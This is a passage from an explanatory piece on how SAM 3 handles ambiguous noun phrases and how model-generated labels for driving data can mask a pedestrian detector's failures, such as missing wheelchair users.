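Developers can define each class in advance when the list of classes is fixed. SAM 3 accepts almost any noun phrase, so its developers had to handle words that reasonable people apply differently. "Mouse" may refer to an animal or a device, a "mirror" may or may not include its frame, and people have different standards for "large". They let annotators reject phrases that were too vague, and designed both the scoring and the model to handle the remaining disagreements.

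For part of the test set, three annotators worked separately on each phrase. Carion and colleagues scored each prediction against whichever of the three answers it matched best. They measured human performance in a similar way. The score was 76.2 for the two annotators who agreed most closely on each phrase, but 55.5 for a random pair. Some of this gap came from different outlines or different counts of objects in a crowd, but annotators also disagreed about whether a phrase applied at all, for example whether a particular vehicle was a "Jeep".

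This scoring is fair to a model that follows one legitimate reading, but it would be a poor test for a car. If two annotators count the woman in the wheelchair as a "pedestrian" and the third doesn't, a model will match at least one of them however it classifies her. A company that needs its car to predict her movements must first decide whether the label includes her.

Disagreement caused a different problem in training. If half the labels for a phrase follow one reading and half follow the other, a model reduces its loss by producing both with 50 per cent confidence. In early versions, users got conflicting and sometimes overlapping outlines. Carion and colleagues therefore added two alternative classifiers, which they call experts. For each training example, they calculate the loss $L_k$ of each expert and adjust only the one with the lower loss:

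$$
k^* = \arg\min_{k \in \{1, 2\}} L_k
$$

Each expert can then specialise in one reading. Another classifier predicts which expert is more likely to fit the labels, and the model uses that expert. The change reduced overlapping outlines by 15 per cent.

DivDis leaves the choice between its classifiers to a person, whereas SAM 3 chooses a reading automatically, using patterns in its training labels. If most of those labels left wheelchair users out of "pedestrian", SAM 3 would probably leave them out too, even for a developer who meant to include them. Its output would be consistent and would answer the prediction question, but it wouldn't show which reading the developer's class required.

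### Automatic labels for driving data

Researchers already use pretrained models to label driving data. *SAM-Enhanced Segmentation on Road Datasets* (2026) uses an earlier Segment Anything Model to convert boxes from the Zenseact Open Dataset into outlines. The boxes already have classes, so the model only has to decide which pixels belong to each object. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) gives a vision-language model the larger task of inferring information about vehicles to improve automatic labels.

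*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) examines whether a car's detector could work without training on labelled driving data. It argues that a conventional detector cannot recognise anything outside its list of classes, and that "a child is not an average pedestrian". A detector that accepts free text could look for "child" or "wheelchair user" without new labels. But the pretrained models give locations in pixels and a car needs them in metres, so other parts of the system have to supply the distances. Meta's *SAM 3.1* improves the tracking of several objects at once but doesn't change how a phrase picks out a class.

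The case for these methods is strong where ordinary usage is clear. Developers don't have to photograph people in every posture to teach a model that someone who has fallen over is still a person. Searching old recordings for "wheelchair" could also reveal cases that the original annotators missed, and developers could then decide whether to count them as pedestrians.

Ordinary usage may still be the wrong guide for a safety case. Even a model that had learned everyday English perfectly would need further instructions to classify a test mannequin as a pedestrian, or to put people pushing bicycles in a separate class.

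Automatic labels also create a problem for testing. Let $\ell$ be the class that a pretrained model assigns to each input, and suppose developers use its labels to test a detector $d$. They want to know the true miss rate, but they measure another quantity:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{true miss rate} &= P\big(d(x) = \text{no} \mid c(x) = \text{yes}\big) \\
\text{measured miss rate} &= P\big(d(x) = \text{no} \mid \ell(x) = \text{yes}\big)
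\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a recording contains 1,000 pedestrians, two of them in wheelchairs. If the pretrained model labels only the other 998 as pedestrians and the detector has learned to copy it, the detector misses both wheelchair users, but its miss rate measured against those labels is zero. Adding more labels from the same model won't reveal the mistake.

SAM 3 proposed outlines for its own training images, and people checked them. A language model trained on those people's decisions later took over much of the checking, which roughly doubled its speed. The language model agreed with the majority of other annotators on 77.7 per cent of decisions about individual outlines, compared with 75.0 per cent for a human checker. This is good evidence that it can imitate the annotators, but measuring agreement with the majority can't reveal a mistake that most of them share.

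For the test images with three sets of labels, annotators drew their outlines without seeing SAM 3's answers. They used an older version of the model as a drawing tool but decided for themselves what to outline. A company testing a pedestrian detector could have part of its recordings labelled the same way.

Annotators sometimes do better when they start from a model's proposals. In a trial on videos, those who began with proposed outlines marked 9 per cent more objects than those who began with only a phrase, though they took about 40 per cent longer. The proposals had drawn their attention to things they might have overlooked, which is a good reason to use proposals when making training labels. But to test whether the model leaves out wheelchair users, developers need at least some annotators to start from the recording without proposals, and must tell them whether wheelchair users count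 as pedestrians.
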